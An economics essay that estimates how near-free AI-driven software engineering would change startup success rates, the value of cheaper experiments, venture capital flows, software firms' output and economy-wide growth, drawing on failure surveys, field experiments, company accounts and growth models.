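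The survey evidence can replace the guess of 0.8. Let e be the share of failed startups with a fatal engineering flaw and S the share of all startups that succeed. The odds of sound engineering are then 1 − e(1 − S), and perfect engineering multiplies the success rate by

1 / [1 − e(1 − S)].

The table holds the present success rate at 9.6% and assumes that engineering flaws are no more common among startups that would fail anyway.

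| Failures with a fatal engineering flaw | Odds of sound engineering | Success rate with perfect engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 9.9% |
| 6% | 0.95 | 10.2% |
| 22% | 0.80 | 12.0% |
| 44% | 0.60 | 15.9% |

The strict count implies a 3–6% gain in the number of successes, and the loosest implies a 66% gain. If engineering accounted for 10–20% of failures, the gain would be 10–22%. These results depend little on the assumed success rate, for which published estimates vary a lot. According to mayhem, the Startup Genome project found that 90% of startups fail, while the Harvard lecturer Shikhar Ghosh found that 75% of venture-backed ones never return cash to investors. If a quarter of startups succeeded and engineering accounted for 22% of failures, the gain would be 20% instead of 25%.

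Startups that needed little engineering are a more direct test. Many companies founded after 2022 sold thin products, such as writing assistants and content generators, built on other firms' AI models. SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) describes how those that closed found early users, then lost their advantage because rivals soon had the same abilities and customers could switch easily. They had built real products, and many had raised money from institutions, but they couldn't earn enough from those products to raise more. This supports the view that the later steps matter most, although the sample contains only companies that closed. AI companies made up just 14% of SimpleClosure's closures in the first half of 2026, a falling share, while AI took 86% of the money investors put into US startups.

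### What the failure data leave out

The four steps are not independent, which can make the gain from perfect engineering larger or smaller. Perfect engineering multiplies the number of successes by 1/p, where p is the chance that a startup's engineering is sound when its other three steps have gone well. If good founders tend to do everything well, p might be 0.95, and successes would rise by about 5% instead of 25%. Weak demand can also cause weak engineering. Fieldbook's co-founder wrote that engineers didn't want to join a company with modest and sporadic growth, so its lack of engineers was partly a result of weak demand.

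The opposite is also possible. The products people want most may be the hardest to build, since somebody would already have built the easy ones. If only 60% of startups with everything else in place could build their product, perfect engineering would raise the number of successes by two-thirds. In the extreme case, where every startup with an engineering flaw had everything else right, perfect engineering would lift the success rate from 9.6% to 15%, even using the strict figure of 6%. That case is very unlikely because most founders report several problems at once, but a mild correlation could easily go in either direction.

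The calculation also changes only the first step, but cheap engineering could make the second and fourth steps more likely too, because it would save money and leave time for more attempts at finding demand. For example, if it raised the probability of being funded long enough from 0.6 to 0.75, the success rate would be 15% instead of 12%.

Most of the evidence comes from venture-backed startups, which are a small and unusual group. Founders start hundreds of thousands of US ventures a year, while the average venture capital firm considers 200 and invests in four (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025). Even among the more than 8,000 startups that one early-stage firm looked at, only about 30% later raised $1 million or more in venture capital from any firm (Jang and Kaplan, 2025, *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*). *Evaluating Selection Bias in Early-Stage Investment Returns* (Kisseleva, Mjøs and Robinson,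 2025) uses records of every new firm in Norway to compare venture-backed firms with firms that looked similar at the start. The venture-backed firms were already worth considerably more at birth, and the gap doubled in five years.

Post-mortems of funded startups probably make engineering look less scarce than it is for everybody else. A startup with $11 million can hire engineers, while two people living on their savings may never finish a first version, and nobody asks them for a post-mortem. Carta (2023), which makes software for tracking who owns a company's shares, counted 543 startups that had shut down so far that year, about half of which had never raised a round of venture capital. *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* (Carta, 2024) counted 254 more in the first three months of 2024. Carta's records don't include why the startups closed.

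Causes of failure also vary by industry. The 2026 CB Insights sample includes 62 healthcare and biotech companies and 54 in food and agriculture, and near-free software engineering wouldn't have fixed a failed drug trial or made people like cultivated meat. Answers from information technology investors are a better match for software, and in Gompers and colleagues' survey those investors put the least blame on technology of any group.

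The largest gap in the failure data is the companies that nobody founded because building the product would have cost too much. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020), in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship*, argue that how long a first product is likely to take largely determines whether high earners find it attractive to start a venture-backed company. Someone who earns $400,000 a year and needs two years to build a first version gives up $800,000 in pay. If coding agents cut the build time to two months, the sacrifice is about $67,000. People who stayed in their jobs for this reason appear in no post-mortem, so failure data understate how much engineering has held startups back. The 12% limits the odds of a startup that somebody founds, but not how many people found one.

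## Cheaper experiments, demand insight and capital

The startup calculations hold the number of attempts fixed, but near-free engineering would let founders make more of them. Teams learn what people want largely by showing them products. A team that can build a prototype in a week instead of three months can test more ideas, and so learn more about demand, with the same money. It also needs less money from investors to find out whether an idea works.

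In the four-step example, perfect engineering raised a startup's chance of success from 9.6% to 12%. Five independent attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success without perfect engineering and 47% with it. If founders could make five attempts for the price of one, most of the gain would come from the extra attempts.

### The value of more attempts

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue that experiments are especially valuable in entrepreneurship because most new ventures fail completely and a few become extremely successful. A firm that tests many ideas can drop the failures and put its money into the best one. The return on this search depends on its best result, unlike output in a weak-link model, which depends mostly on the worst input.

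Economists often describe such lopsided payoffs with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest payoff is 1, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is x^(−α). The tail exponent α measures how rare the big successes are, and a lower α means that they are more common. Among n independent ideas, the best one is typically worth about as much as the level that one idea in n exceeds. Setting x^(−α) equal to 1/n gives

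x = n^(1/α).

When α is above 1, the expected value of the best idea grows at this rate once n is more than a handful. When α is 1 or less, the expected value is infinite, so the formula does not apply. With α at 1.5, the formula gives a 4.6-fold increase in the expected value of the best idea for ten times as many tries. The exact increase for a firm that goes from one try to ten is 4.2-fold.

| Tail exponent α | Best result with 2 times the tries | With 10 times | With 100 times |
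|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Data in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) give a rough idea of α. For 1,538 US startups that raised their first round between 2002 and 2010 and later had an exit of known value, the average exit was worth 10.2 times the capital raised, and the median 3.5 times. A Pareto distribution with the same ratio of average to median has an α of about 1.25. α for new ideas may differ, because these startups had already done well enough to be bought or go public.

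Unlike the O-ring and weak-link formulas, n^(1/α) has no ceiling, but the size of the market still limits the gain. If 3,000 clinics are each worth $5,000 to the dental company, no dental product can bring it more than $15 million. A company that looks for ideas in every industry has a larger potential market, but it has to learn about customers it doesn't know.

Engineering is also only part of the cost of a test. Suppose the dental company spends $30,000 building each prototype and $20,000 finding clinics to try it, training their staff and answering their questions. It can run 12 tests for $600,000. With free engineering it can run 30, which is 2.5 times as many, and at α = 1.5 the best result is 1.8 times as good. In general, if engineering is a share s of the cost of a test, making it free multiplies the number of tests by 1/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law. A company could run ten times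 as many tests only if engineering were 90% of the cost. That is plausible for a phone game whose makers can find testers online, but much less so for software that runs a clinic.

### When extra attempts add little

The formula assumes independent ideas. At α = 1.5, the best result from ten independent ideas is 4.6 times as good as the result from one, but only 2.9 times as good if the ten are five pairs of near-duplicates. Rival startups also duplicate each other, as the makers of thin AI writing tools found. Firms that ask the same few AI models what to build will probably get similar answers, so the number of independent ideas may grow much more slowly than the number of products.

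Tests also use up customers' attention. To tell reliably whether a new version of a product raises the share of clinics that buy from 5% to 10%, a company needs about 435 clinics in each of two groups. The dental company's 3,000 clinics are enough for three such tests, while a consumer app with a million users could run more than a thousand. Smaller tests would often lead the company to choose the wrong version. The flat app-store figures suggest that attention is also limited for developers as a whole.

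Clinics on annual contracts decide once a year whether to renew, so it takes a year to learn whether they stay. If the dental company also needs three months to build a product, automated engineering that cut the build time to zero would shorten each round from 15 months to 12, and the company would get through only 25% more rounds. It could run several tests at once, but it would then run out of clinics to test on sooner.

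### The fall in startup costs after 2006

Cloud computing is a historical test of the argument. Internet startups used to buy servers, networking equipment and database software before they had any customers. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts, and startups could pay for more as they grew. The investor Marc Andreessen estimated that the cost of a unit of computing fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved them to its own, which were cheaper at that scale.

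Ewens and colleagues compared eight industry segments where the cloud helped startups a lot, such as software, media and retail, with segments where it helped little, such as drugs and semiconductors. Their sample covers 8,961 startups that first raised venture capital between 2002 and 2010.

| Outcome after 2006 | Change in cloud-exposed industries, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Size of first round | 15–27% smaller |
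| Chance that an investor joins the board at the first round | 14–21% lower |
| Chance of a follow-on round | lower |
| Chance of failure | higher |
| Rise in valuation between first and second rounds | 15–20% larger |
| Total capital raised after three years | no difference |

The number of startups receiving a first round nearly doubled in industries exposed to the cloud, from about 375 a year to over 700. It rose from about 350 to 450 in the others, so about 30% growth would probably have happened in the exposed industries anyway. Investors adopted an approach known in the industry as "spray and pray", in which they put a little money into many startups, supervised them less and dropped most of them. They took fewer board seats, though this fall is statistically clear only among investors who were already active before 2006.

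The extra startups had younger founders, and fewer of their teams included someone who had started a company before. More of them failed, but those that raised a second round gained more in value, and those that sold or went public were worth more relative to the capital they had raised. Ewens and colleagues conclude that cheaper experiments mostly let in ideas with a low chance of success and a high payoff, rather than ideas that were worse in every way.

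Their model explains why. An investor pays X for a first round and learns whether the startup looks promising. If it does, the investor pays Y for a second round, after which the startup succeeds with probability p_S and is worth V. The first round is worth paying for if the chance p₁ of a promising start is at least

X / (p_S × V − Y).

If V is $100 million, p_S is 40% and Y is $10 million, the denominator, p_S × V − Y, is $30 million. A $4 million first round then requires a 13.3% chance of a promising start, and a $2 million round requires 6.7%. Halving the cost of the test therefore admits ideas that are half as likely to work, so the n^(1/α) formula, which treats every new try as equal to the old ones, overstates the gain.

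Cheaper tests let an investor back more startups, but the supply of good untested ideas and the cost of growth limit the gain. With the same numbers and p₁ at 20%, a startup with a $4 million first round needs $6 million on average, because one in five also receives the $10 million second round. A $60 million fund can back ten such startups and expect 0.8 big successes. If first rounds cost $2 million, it can back 15 and expect 1.2. But if the only ideas left have a p₁ of 10%, it can back 20 and still expect only 0.8. Even if first rounds were free, the fund could expect no more than 2.4 successes at the original odds, because it would still have to pay for the second rounds.

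Cloud-exposed startups raised less in their first two years, but those that survived for three or more had raised as much as other startups. Amazon's service delayed the need for capital until founders and investors knew more, without reducing how much a successful company eventually needed. Ewens and colleagues also warn that investors moved towards ideas they could test quickly and cheaply, which lowered the relative share of complex technologies. They mention cancer treatments and renewable energy as fields where learning is slow and expensive.

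Because failures and payoffs both rose, the effect on the total value of new companies is unclear. The comparison is also valid only if no other change favored the same industries after 2006. Ewens and colleagues checked the most obvious candidates, and their results held when they excluded either startups connected with smartphone apps or 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital.

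### The same shift after ChatGPT

Generative AI seems to have had a similar but smaller effect on funding so far. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, compared venture capital firms that had invested mainly in industries and states with many AI-exposed jobs to firms that had not. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed firms made 7–8% more investments and their first rounds were about 12% smaller, with no statistically significant change in the total they invested. The number of new startups rose by about 6% in the more exposed markets. Enthusiasm for AI could explain the extra investments, but it would normally make rounds larger, so the smaller rounds are better evidence that starting a company had become cheaper.

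Gupta and colleagues argue that AI differs from the cloud because it saves labor throughout a company's life, not just at the start. Their results for existing startups support this. After ChatGPT's release, a startup whose work was fully exposed to AI increased its code contributions on GitHub by 64%, and its chance of being in the top fifth for sales rose by about 25%. It had also raised about 50% more capital in total. The typical startup in the sample had an exposure of 31%, which implies that it raised about 13% more capital.

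Productive startups may therefore raise more money. Investors want to fund growing companies, which can spend the money on sales and advertising. The data on first rounds end in 2024, before autonomous coding agents arrived, so the effect on the cost of starting a company may be larger now.

### Knowing where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 young startups in an online program at the business school INSEAD. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard), all of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random half also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

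Buteau's summary in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work* describes the case studies. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, a single product manager could release features continuously without an engineering team. Ryz Labs built several prototypes in parallel, the strategy the n^(1/α) formula describes. The control group learned about customer profiles and how to test whether a business idea is sound.

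The table shows the experiment's results and each outcome's status in the registered plan (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*).

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI discovered | 44% more | primary |
| Paying customers | 18% more likely to gain them | part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | secondary |
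| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | secondary |
| Outside capital wanted | 39.5% less | secondary |
| Demand for labor | no change | secondary |

The result on customers is fairly solid. The 18% higher chance is a difference of 11 percentage points, from about 61% to 72%. With 255 treated startups and 260 controls, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true gain is probably between 3 and 19 points.

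The revenue figure is much less certain, because the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which includes only about 25 treated startups. One startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program. If the average control startup had earned $2,000, a dozen successes like that would have been enough to produce the whole 1.9-fold difference. The plan was to cap extreme financial values, which limits the effect of any single startup but still leaves the result dependent on a small group. The startups also reported their own revenue. An increase in revenue is believable, especially since more startups gained customers, but its true size could be far from 1.9-fold.

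The skewed gains fit the Pareto argument that better experiments should mostly raise the best outcomes. Companies that were already ahead don't seem to account for the skew. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* reports that startups that started with more customers, revenue or funding did not gain more, and neither did those with technical founders.

Because both groups had cheap engineering, the experiment measures the value of knowing how to reorganise a company around it, not the value of the engineering itself. Kim, Kim and Koning call working this out the mapping problem. Their result means that startups with the same tools can perform very differently, and that an hour of teaching a week can remove part of the difference. This knowledge complements engineering and is cheap to acquire compared with distribution or capital. Access to AI alone may do little. When Delecourt, Holtz and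 Koning gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp, they found no detectable gain in revenue or profit on average, although stronger businesses did better with it than weaker ones.

The evidence on demand insight is mixed. According to Buteau, the extra tasks were internal, such as building products and designing web pages, and treated startups did no more customer discovery than the others. Yet more of the treated startups won paying customers, even though the control group was the one learning about customers. Some probably learned what people wanted by offering them a working product. Others may have built a better product for a need they already understood, in which case they gained no insight from the code.

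The fall in capital demand, about $220,000, is based on what founders said they expected to raise, so it may not mean they needed less capital. One of the case studies described Ranger, which automated its service and so put off raising venture capital, and this may have persuaded founders that it was sensible to ask for less. Their later fundraising will show whether they needed less, and Gupta and colleagues' data suggest that successful startups go on to raise more.

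Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the startups lasted. The plan's primary outcomes included whether they were still operating six months after the program, but the paper appeared in March 2026, before six months had passed. The experiment did not measure the quality of the work either. The startups' uses of AI included planning clinical trials without a specialist to check the plans, according to Thinking Aides. In O-ring production, a startup like that can complete more tasks for ten weeks and then fail because of one mistake.

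### Small teams with high valuations

If AI reduces the capital and staff that a company needs, startups built around it should be smaller than other startups of the same value. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares such startups with others of the same industry and age, using companies from the startup program Y Combinator and US venture-backed firms that closed their first financing between 2020 and 2024. The AI startups had 25% fewer employees, a 13% higher share of engineers and fewer layers of management, but their valuations were similar, so they were worth about a third more per employee.

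Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* reports that the engineers' share of staff rises by 5 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 38% to 43%. In a team that is 25% smaller, that means about 15% fewer engineers and 31% fewer people in all other jobs. AI-native startups therefore save more on sales, operations and administration than on engineering, which is surprising if engineering is the input that AI replaces.

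AI-native startups seem to have smaller teams because they build AI into the product, which lets customers get work done without the company's staff. Startups whose job advertisements mentioned tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot did not have smaller teams. The difference was largest in services, where AI-native firms were about 70% smaller. A company that sells automated bookkeeping doesn't need bookkeepers, but it still has to find clients.

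These comparisons don't show that AI made the companies more valuable per employee. Y Combinator startups choose whether to carry an AI label, and in an investment boom they have a good reason to. Founders who choose AI products may also be better engineers or prefer small teams. The samples include only startups that attracted investors or got into Y Combinator. Most importantly, a valuation is an investor's guess about future profits. If investors pay a premium for anything connected with AI, a small AI startup can be worth as much as a larger company with more revenue. Kim and Koning's evidence on team size is much stronger than their evidence on productivity.

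### Where venture capital is going

Venture money is both spreading across more startups and concentrating in a few companies. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* counts 4,154 US startups that raised venture capital for the first time in the first nine months of 2025. That annualizes to 5,539, which is 18% more than in 2024 and close to the 2021 record of 5,722. The average first round was about $4.0 million, up from $3.8 million in 2024. First rounds are not shrinking across the market, even if they are smaller in AI-exposed industries than they would otherwise have been.

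Most venture capital goes elsewhere. US startups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the five largest deals made up 73.2% of that, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026). NVCA, the US venture capital association, put the total for the first three quarters at $515.8 billion, about 44% above the previous full-year record. AI companies raised 82.7% of that $515.8 billion.

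Huge deals for a few AI companies don't necessarily leave other startups short of capital. Excluding the five largest deals, investors put about $72 billion into startups in the first quarter. A full year at that rate would total about four-fifths of the 2021 record.

The concentration among investors may matter more to founders. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that five firms raised 73.1% of new venture fund money in the first quarter. Over three quarters, funds of $500 million or more took 78.1%, and only 81 first-time funds finished raising money, which NVCA says puts the year on course for the lowest total in a decade. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that large funds also hold 58.7% of the money raised but not yet invested, up from 39.9% ten years earlier.

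A fund of that size can't easily invest in thousands of small experiments, because its partners have limited time to choose and supervise them. This is less of a problem for a founder who can use cheap engineering to build and test a product on savings. It becomes a problem if the test succeeds and the founder needs several million dollars for sales staff and advertising, because fewer investors now decide who gets that money.

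## An estimate for a software company whose engineering is nearly free

The weak-link formula can estimate the gain for a single software company using engineering's share of costs and the elasticity of substitution, σ. Company accounts give a good idea of the share, but the evidence on σ gives only a range. With a share of 25% and σ between 0.25 and 0.5, free engineering would raise a company's output by 10–33% if its other inputs stayed the same. If the company could spend everything it saved on those inputs, output would rise by 47–78%.

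### What software companies spend on engineering

The table shows how three companies divided their total costs. Salesforce and HubSpot sell software for managing customer relationships, and Atlassian makes the project-tracking program Jira. The figures come from Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026), HubSpot's 2025 accounts and the results Atlassian (2026) published in August.

| Company and financial year | Research and development | Sales and marketing | Administration | Hosting, support and other delivery costs |
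|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, to January 2026 | 18% | 43% | 9% | 28% |
| HubSpot, 2025 | 29% | 44% | 10% | 16% |
| Atlassian, to June 2026 | 50% | 23% | 12% | 15% |

The accounts don't list hosting separately but combine it with support staff and other costs of serving customers. Hosting is a small expense at young companies. SaaS Capital's *Spending Benchmarks for Private B2B SaaS Companies* (2026) reports that among firms with $3–5 million in annual subscription revenue, median spending on hosting is 5% of that revenue, compared with 10% for customer support and 12% for selling.

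Research and development accounts for 24% of the three companies' combined costs. In wider surveys, its share of revenue is similar. The investor Tunguz calculated in 2022 that R&D had risen from 24% to 28% of revenue across public software companies in six years, and Aleph's *What's the median R&D as % of revenue for SaaS?* (2026) reports a median of 27% among 342 companies. Shares of revenue and shares of costs are nearly the same for a typical software company, because its costs roughly equal its revenue. Tunguz found that the median of 69 public business-software firms had a gross margin of 76% and a net margin of −0.9%, because selling and product development used up almost all of the gross profit.

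A 25% engineering share is therefore a reasonable round number, though research and development isn't quite the same as engineering. It usually includes product managers who work out what customers want, and free engineering wouldn't replace all of their work. But some engineering spending appears elsewhere in the accounts. HubSpot spent another $131 million in 2025 on software that it recorded as an asset, and counting that would raise its engineering share from 29% to nearly a third.

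### The gain for one company

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year, $25 million of it on engineering. The table shows the company's output, as a multiple of its present level, once engineering is free and unlimited. The estimates apply the two weak-link formulas from the economy-wide estimate to one firm, and add a middle case in which only half of the saved money buys anything useful.

| σ | Other inputs stay the same | Half of the savings buys more of them | All of the savings buys more of them |
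|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.77 | 3.16 |

Output is a third higher in the last column than in the first at every σ, because the saved $25 million buys a third more sales, support and customer research at today's prices.

Few companies could reach the last column quickly. HubSpot spent $1.38 billion on sales and marketing in 2025 and ended the year with about 41,000 more customers than it started with, or $34,000 for each one added. Each customer pays about $11,400 a year. If HubSpot moved its entire research and development budget into sales and marketing, and each added customer still cost $34,000, it would add another 27,000 customers a year, which is 9% of its present base. A new customer actually costs less than $34,000 to win, since the sales and marketing budget also covers replacing customers who leave and selling upgrades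 to others. But additional customers would probably be harder to win.

In March 2026 Atlassian announced about 1,600 job cuts to "self-fund further investment in AI and Enterprise Sales", according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). In the quarter that ended in June, its revenue was 28% higher than a year earlier, while spending had risen by 24% on marketing and sales and by only 8% on research and development. Much of the extra revenue went to profit, and the operating margin rose from −2% to 12%. Atlassian expects a margin of only 4.5% for the following year, so that quarter may overstate the improvement.

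### Which elasticity to believe

Most of the direct evidence favors a low σ. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for the work between writing code and releasing it, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy. A σ of 0.3 would give this company a 13% gain with other inputs fixed. The higher values come from computers' share of income over 20 years, which implies a σ of 0.66 or more.

Company accounts provide another check. If engineering became a quarter cheaper, its share of costs should fall from 25% to 21% at σ = 0.25, or to 22% at σ = 0.5. The share changed by less than 0.2 percentage points at each of the three companies in their latest financial years. Salesforce also expects to keep spending about the same percentage of revenue on research and development.

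Taken alone, the steady share would suggest a σ near 1. But engineering may not have become much cheaper for these companies yet, which would fit the modest rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. All three were also building AI products, so they had more to build than usual. In Aleph's survey, by contrast, the median fell from 35% of revenue to 27% in one year, although a different mix of respondents could explain the drop.

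A σ of 0.25–0.5 is the best estimate for the first few years, and 0.75 is possible once companies have reorganised.

The formula fits software companies imperfectly. It assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, but a company writes a program once and can sell it any number of times. Engineering is therefore partly a fixed cost, and making it free may do more to bring in new firms than to enlarge existing ones. The formula also uses engineering's share of costs to measure what engineering adds, but fast-growing companies spend on products that will earn money only years later.

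### Two other ways to estimate the gain

The O-ring model and the startup failure data give estimates of a similar size.

| Method | Assumption | What rises | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak links | σ of 0.25–0.5, other inputs fixed | output of an existing company | 1.10–1.33 |
| O-ring | engineering now preserves 80–95% of the product's value | value of one product | 1.05–1.25 |
| Startup failures | engineering causes 10–20% of failures | number of startups that succeed | 1.10–1.22 |

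The weak-link formula covers the amount of engineering, while the O-ring cap covers only its quality and so omits the value of new features. The failure data cover only whether a startup survives, so an estimate based on them leaves out any gain to a company that would have succeeded anyway, even if free engineering doubles its size.

Multiplying the three results together would count some of the gain twice. Companies already pay engineers to prevent and fix faults, so the 25% cost share includes spending on quality, and the weak-link figure already includes part of the O-ring gain. The ranges also agree so closely partly by luck, since nobody has measured the quality of companies' engineering and the 10–20% is a judgment based on conflicting surveys. Still, a much larger gain with other inputs fixed would require a high σ, unusually bad engineering, or many startups that had everything except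 a working product.

### Why the economy gains less than the firm

The firm-level table describes a company that gets free engineering while its customers and prices stay the same. In practice, its rivals can rent the same coding agents.

Suppose ten dental software companies each serve 240 of the 3,000 clinics in their market, which leaves 600 clinics without software. If only one company gets free engineering and grows by a third, it gains 80 clinics. If it draws them evenly from all the clinics it doesn't serve, about 63 leave a rival and 17 are buying software for the first time. When all ten companies do the same, the clinics they take from one another cancel out, and the industry gains about 170 clinics, or 7%. Clinics may also get better software, and that gain doesn't cancel out.

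App-store data fit this example, with many more new apps but no increase in their use. Demirer and colleagues cite similar results from other markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Goldberg and Lam found that a surge of new pictures on a stock-image site took sales from existing sellers.

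Competition also determines who gets the gain. At σ = 0.5, with all the savings spent on other inputs, a company makes 78% more output for the same money, so each unit costs 44% less. If competition lowers prices by the same 44% and clinics buy only 20% more software, the industry's revenue falls by about a third and the gain goes to the clinics.

Investors seem to have considered this possibility. The Next Web reports that Atlassian's shares lost more than half their value between January and March 2026, during a sell-off driven by fears that AI agents would make existing business software obsolete. Investors also feared that customers would write their own programs, so the fall doesn't measure price competition alone. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) lists advantages that still protect established companies, including distribution, customer data and the cost of switching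 to another product. A company with these advantages can keep more of its savings.

Even if companies kept all their savings on engineering, those savings alone would be worth little to shareholders. In a thought experiment, Tunguz halved research and development spending at every public software company. The typical net margin rose from 4.4% to 15.8%, but the companies' total value rose by only about 3%, or $465 billion. Raising their revenue growth by 30% added five times as much. The estimate is rough, because the regression behind it explains only 23% of the differences in value between companies. But like the weak-link result, it suggests that free engineering is worth most to a company that can turn it into sales.

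For the whole economy, the gain also shrinks because software is a small part of GDP. Jones and Tonetti's 2% gain at σ = 0.5 assumes infinite output from the software sector. If free engineering raises the sector's output by only 33%, the same formula gives a GDP gain of 0.5%, or about $150 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If the sector also spends its savings on other inputs, raising its output by 78%, the gain is 0.9%. Like the 2% estimate, these figures leave out new uses for software.

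Some of the benefit to users wouldn't appear in GDP. If a dental clinic used to pay $8,000 a year for software and now pays $5,000 for a better version, the dentist will spend the $3,000 elsewhere or charge patients less, and that does affect GDP. The better quality counts only if statisticians' price index for software captures it. National accountants also value the programs that businesses write for themselves at what they cost to make, so a scheduling tool that a dentist builds in an afternoon with a coding agent adds almost nothing to measured output, even if it saves the receptionist an hour a day.

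### What changes the answer most

The middle case gives a 33% gain, assuming σ = 0.5, a 25% engineering share and other inputs fixed. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.25 to 0.75 | 10% to 137% |
| Engineering's share of costs | 18% (Salesforce) to 50% (Atlassian) | 22% to 99% |
| Share of the savings that buys other inputs | none to all | 33% to 78% |
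| Improvement in the other inputs from AI | none to 20% | 33% to 60% |

σ matters most, and it is also the assumption with the weakest evidence. The cost share comes next, but any company can look up its own. An Atlassian has much more to gain than a Salesforce because it relies less on a sales force and spends more of its money on the work that AI does best.

The last row shows that, at σ = 0.25, a 10% improvement in all the other inputs is worth as much to the company as unlimited free engineering. Some of these improvements may be cheap, since startups in the INSEAD experiment won more customers after learning how others had reorganised around AI.

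AI has begun to lower these other costs. HubSpot's customer base grew by 16% in 2025, yet its spending on the staff who serve subscribers fell slightly, which it attributes partly to AI that answers customers' questions. HubSpot spent some of that saving on computing. Its hosting and outside subscriptions cost $65 million more, partly because it was adding AI features. Salesforce expects sales and administration to take a smaller share of its revenue over time, partly because of AI. Savings in sales are less evident so far. HubSpot spent $116 million more on sales staff than the year before, mainly because it hired more people.

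### If AI automates half of all costs

To automate half of its costs, Atlassian would only have to automate engineering. HubSpot would have to automate engineering, administration and about a quarter of sales and marketing. Salesforce would have to automate engineering, administration and more than half of sales and marketing. The table compares the case where half of costs are automated with the original one, again as a multiple of present output.

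| σ | Quarter of costs, other inputs fixed | Half of costs, other inputs fixed | Quarter of costs, savings spent on other inputs | Half of costs, savings spent on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.37 | 8.00 | 3.16 | 16.00 |

Doubling the automated share more than doubles the gain, because each cost that AI takes over no longer limits what the rest of the company can produce. At σ = 0.5 with other inputs fixed, output rises by 100% instead of 33%. A company that automates only its engineering should therefore expect a modest gain, while one that also automates much of its support, administration and selling could grow several times over.

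The largest multiples are not believable for most companies, because the formula doesn't limit the number of customers. A dental software company with 240 clinics can't grow sixteenfold in a market of 3,000, and to grow even fourfold it would have to take most of its new clinics from rivals with the same tools. The savings would also buy less than the table assumes, because rivals with the same savings would bid up the price of salespeople and advertising.

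## What the bottlenecks imply for takeoff forecasts

Free engineering would raise a software company's output once, and the company would then grow at its old pace. In a takeoff, each gain would help produce the next, so the economy, or AI itself, would speed up rapidly. Forecasters often treat faster economic growth and faster AI progress as one event, but the two have different bottlenecks. Economic growth depends on every kind of work that people still do, from nursing to selling software, while AI progress depends on a few laboratories that have plenty of demand but not enough computing power. AI could therefore improve very quickly for years while the economy kept growing at about 2%.

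### Automation that pays for more automation

The 2% gain from unlimited software is static, but Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce automation. Each year the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which makes people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Output then grows faster, because machines improve faster than people, and the larger economy funds more research. The loop runs more slowly because tasks are weak links, with σ at 0.3, and because each new idea takes more effort to find than the last.

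Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. The slow case continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. The figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| | Historical pattern | Computer-like progress everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement over people's | 3.6% | 9.5% |
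| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the fast case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between. The fast case starts with 4.2% growth, about twice the US average, so the real economy would have to speed up a lot to match that starting rate.

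Φ (phi) measures how much extra output eventually comes back from 1% more output. If the economy is 1% larger, it does 1% more research, which in the long run yields only a third of 1% more ideas because ideas get harder to find. In the slow case, 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better. The gain from machines counts with a weight of 0.57, which is capital's long-run share of income (just over 36%) divided by labor's. So

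Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95.

In the fast case, 1% more ideas makes machines 9.96% better, and the same sum gives 2.06.

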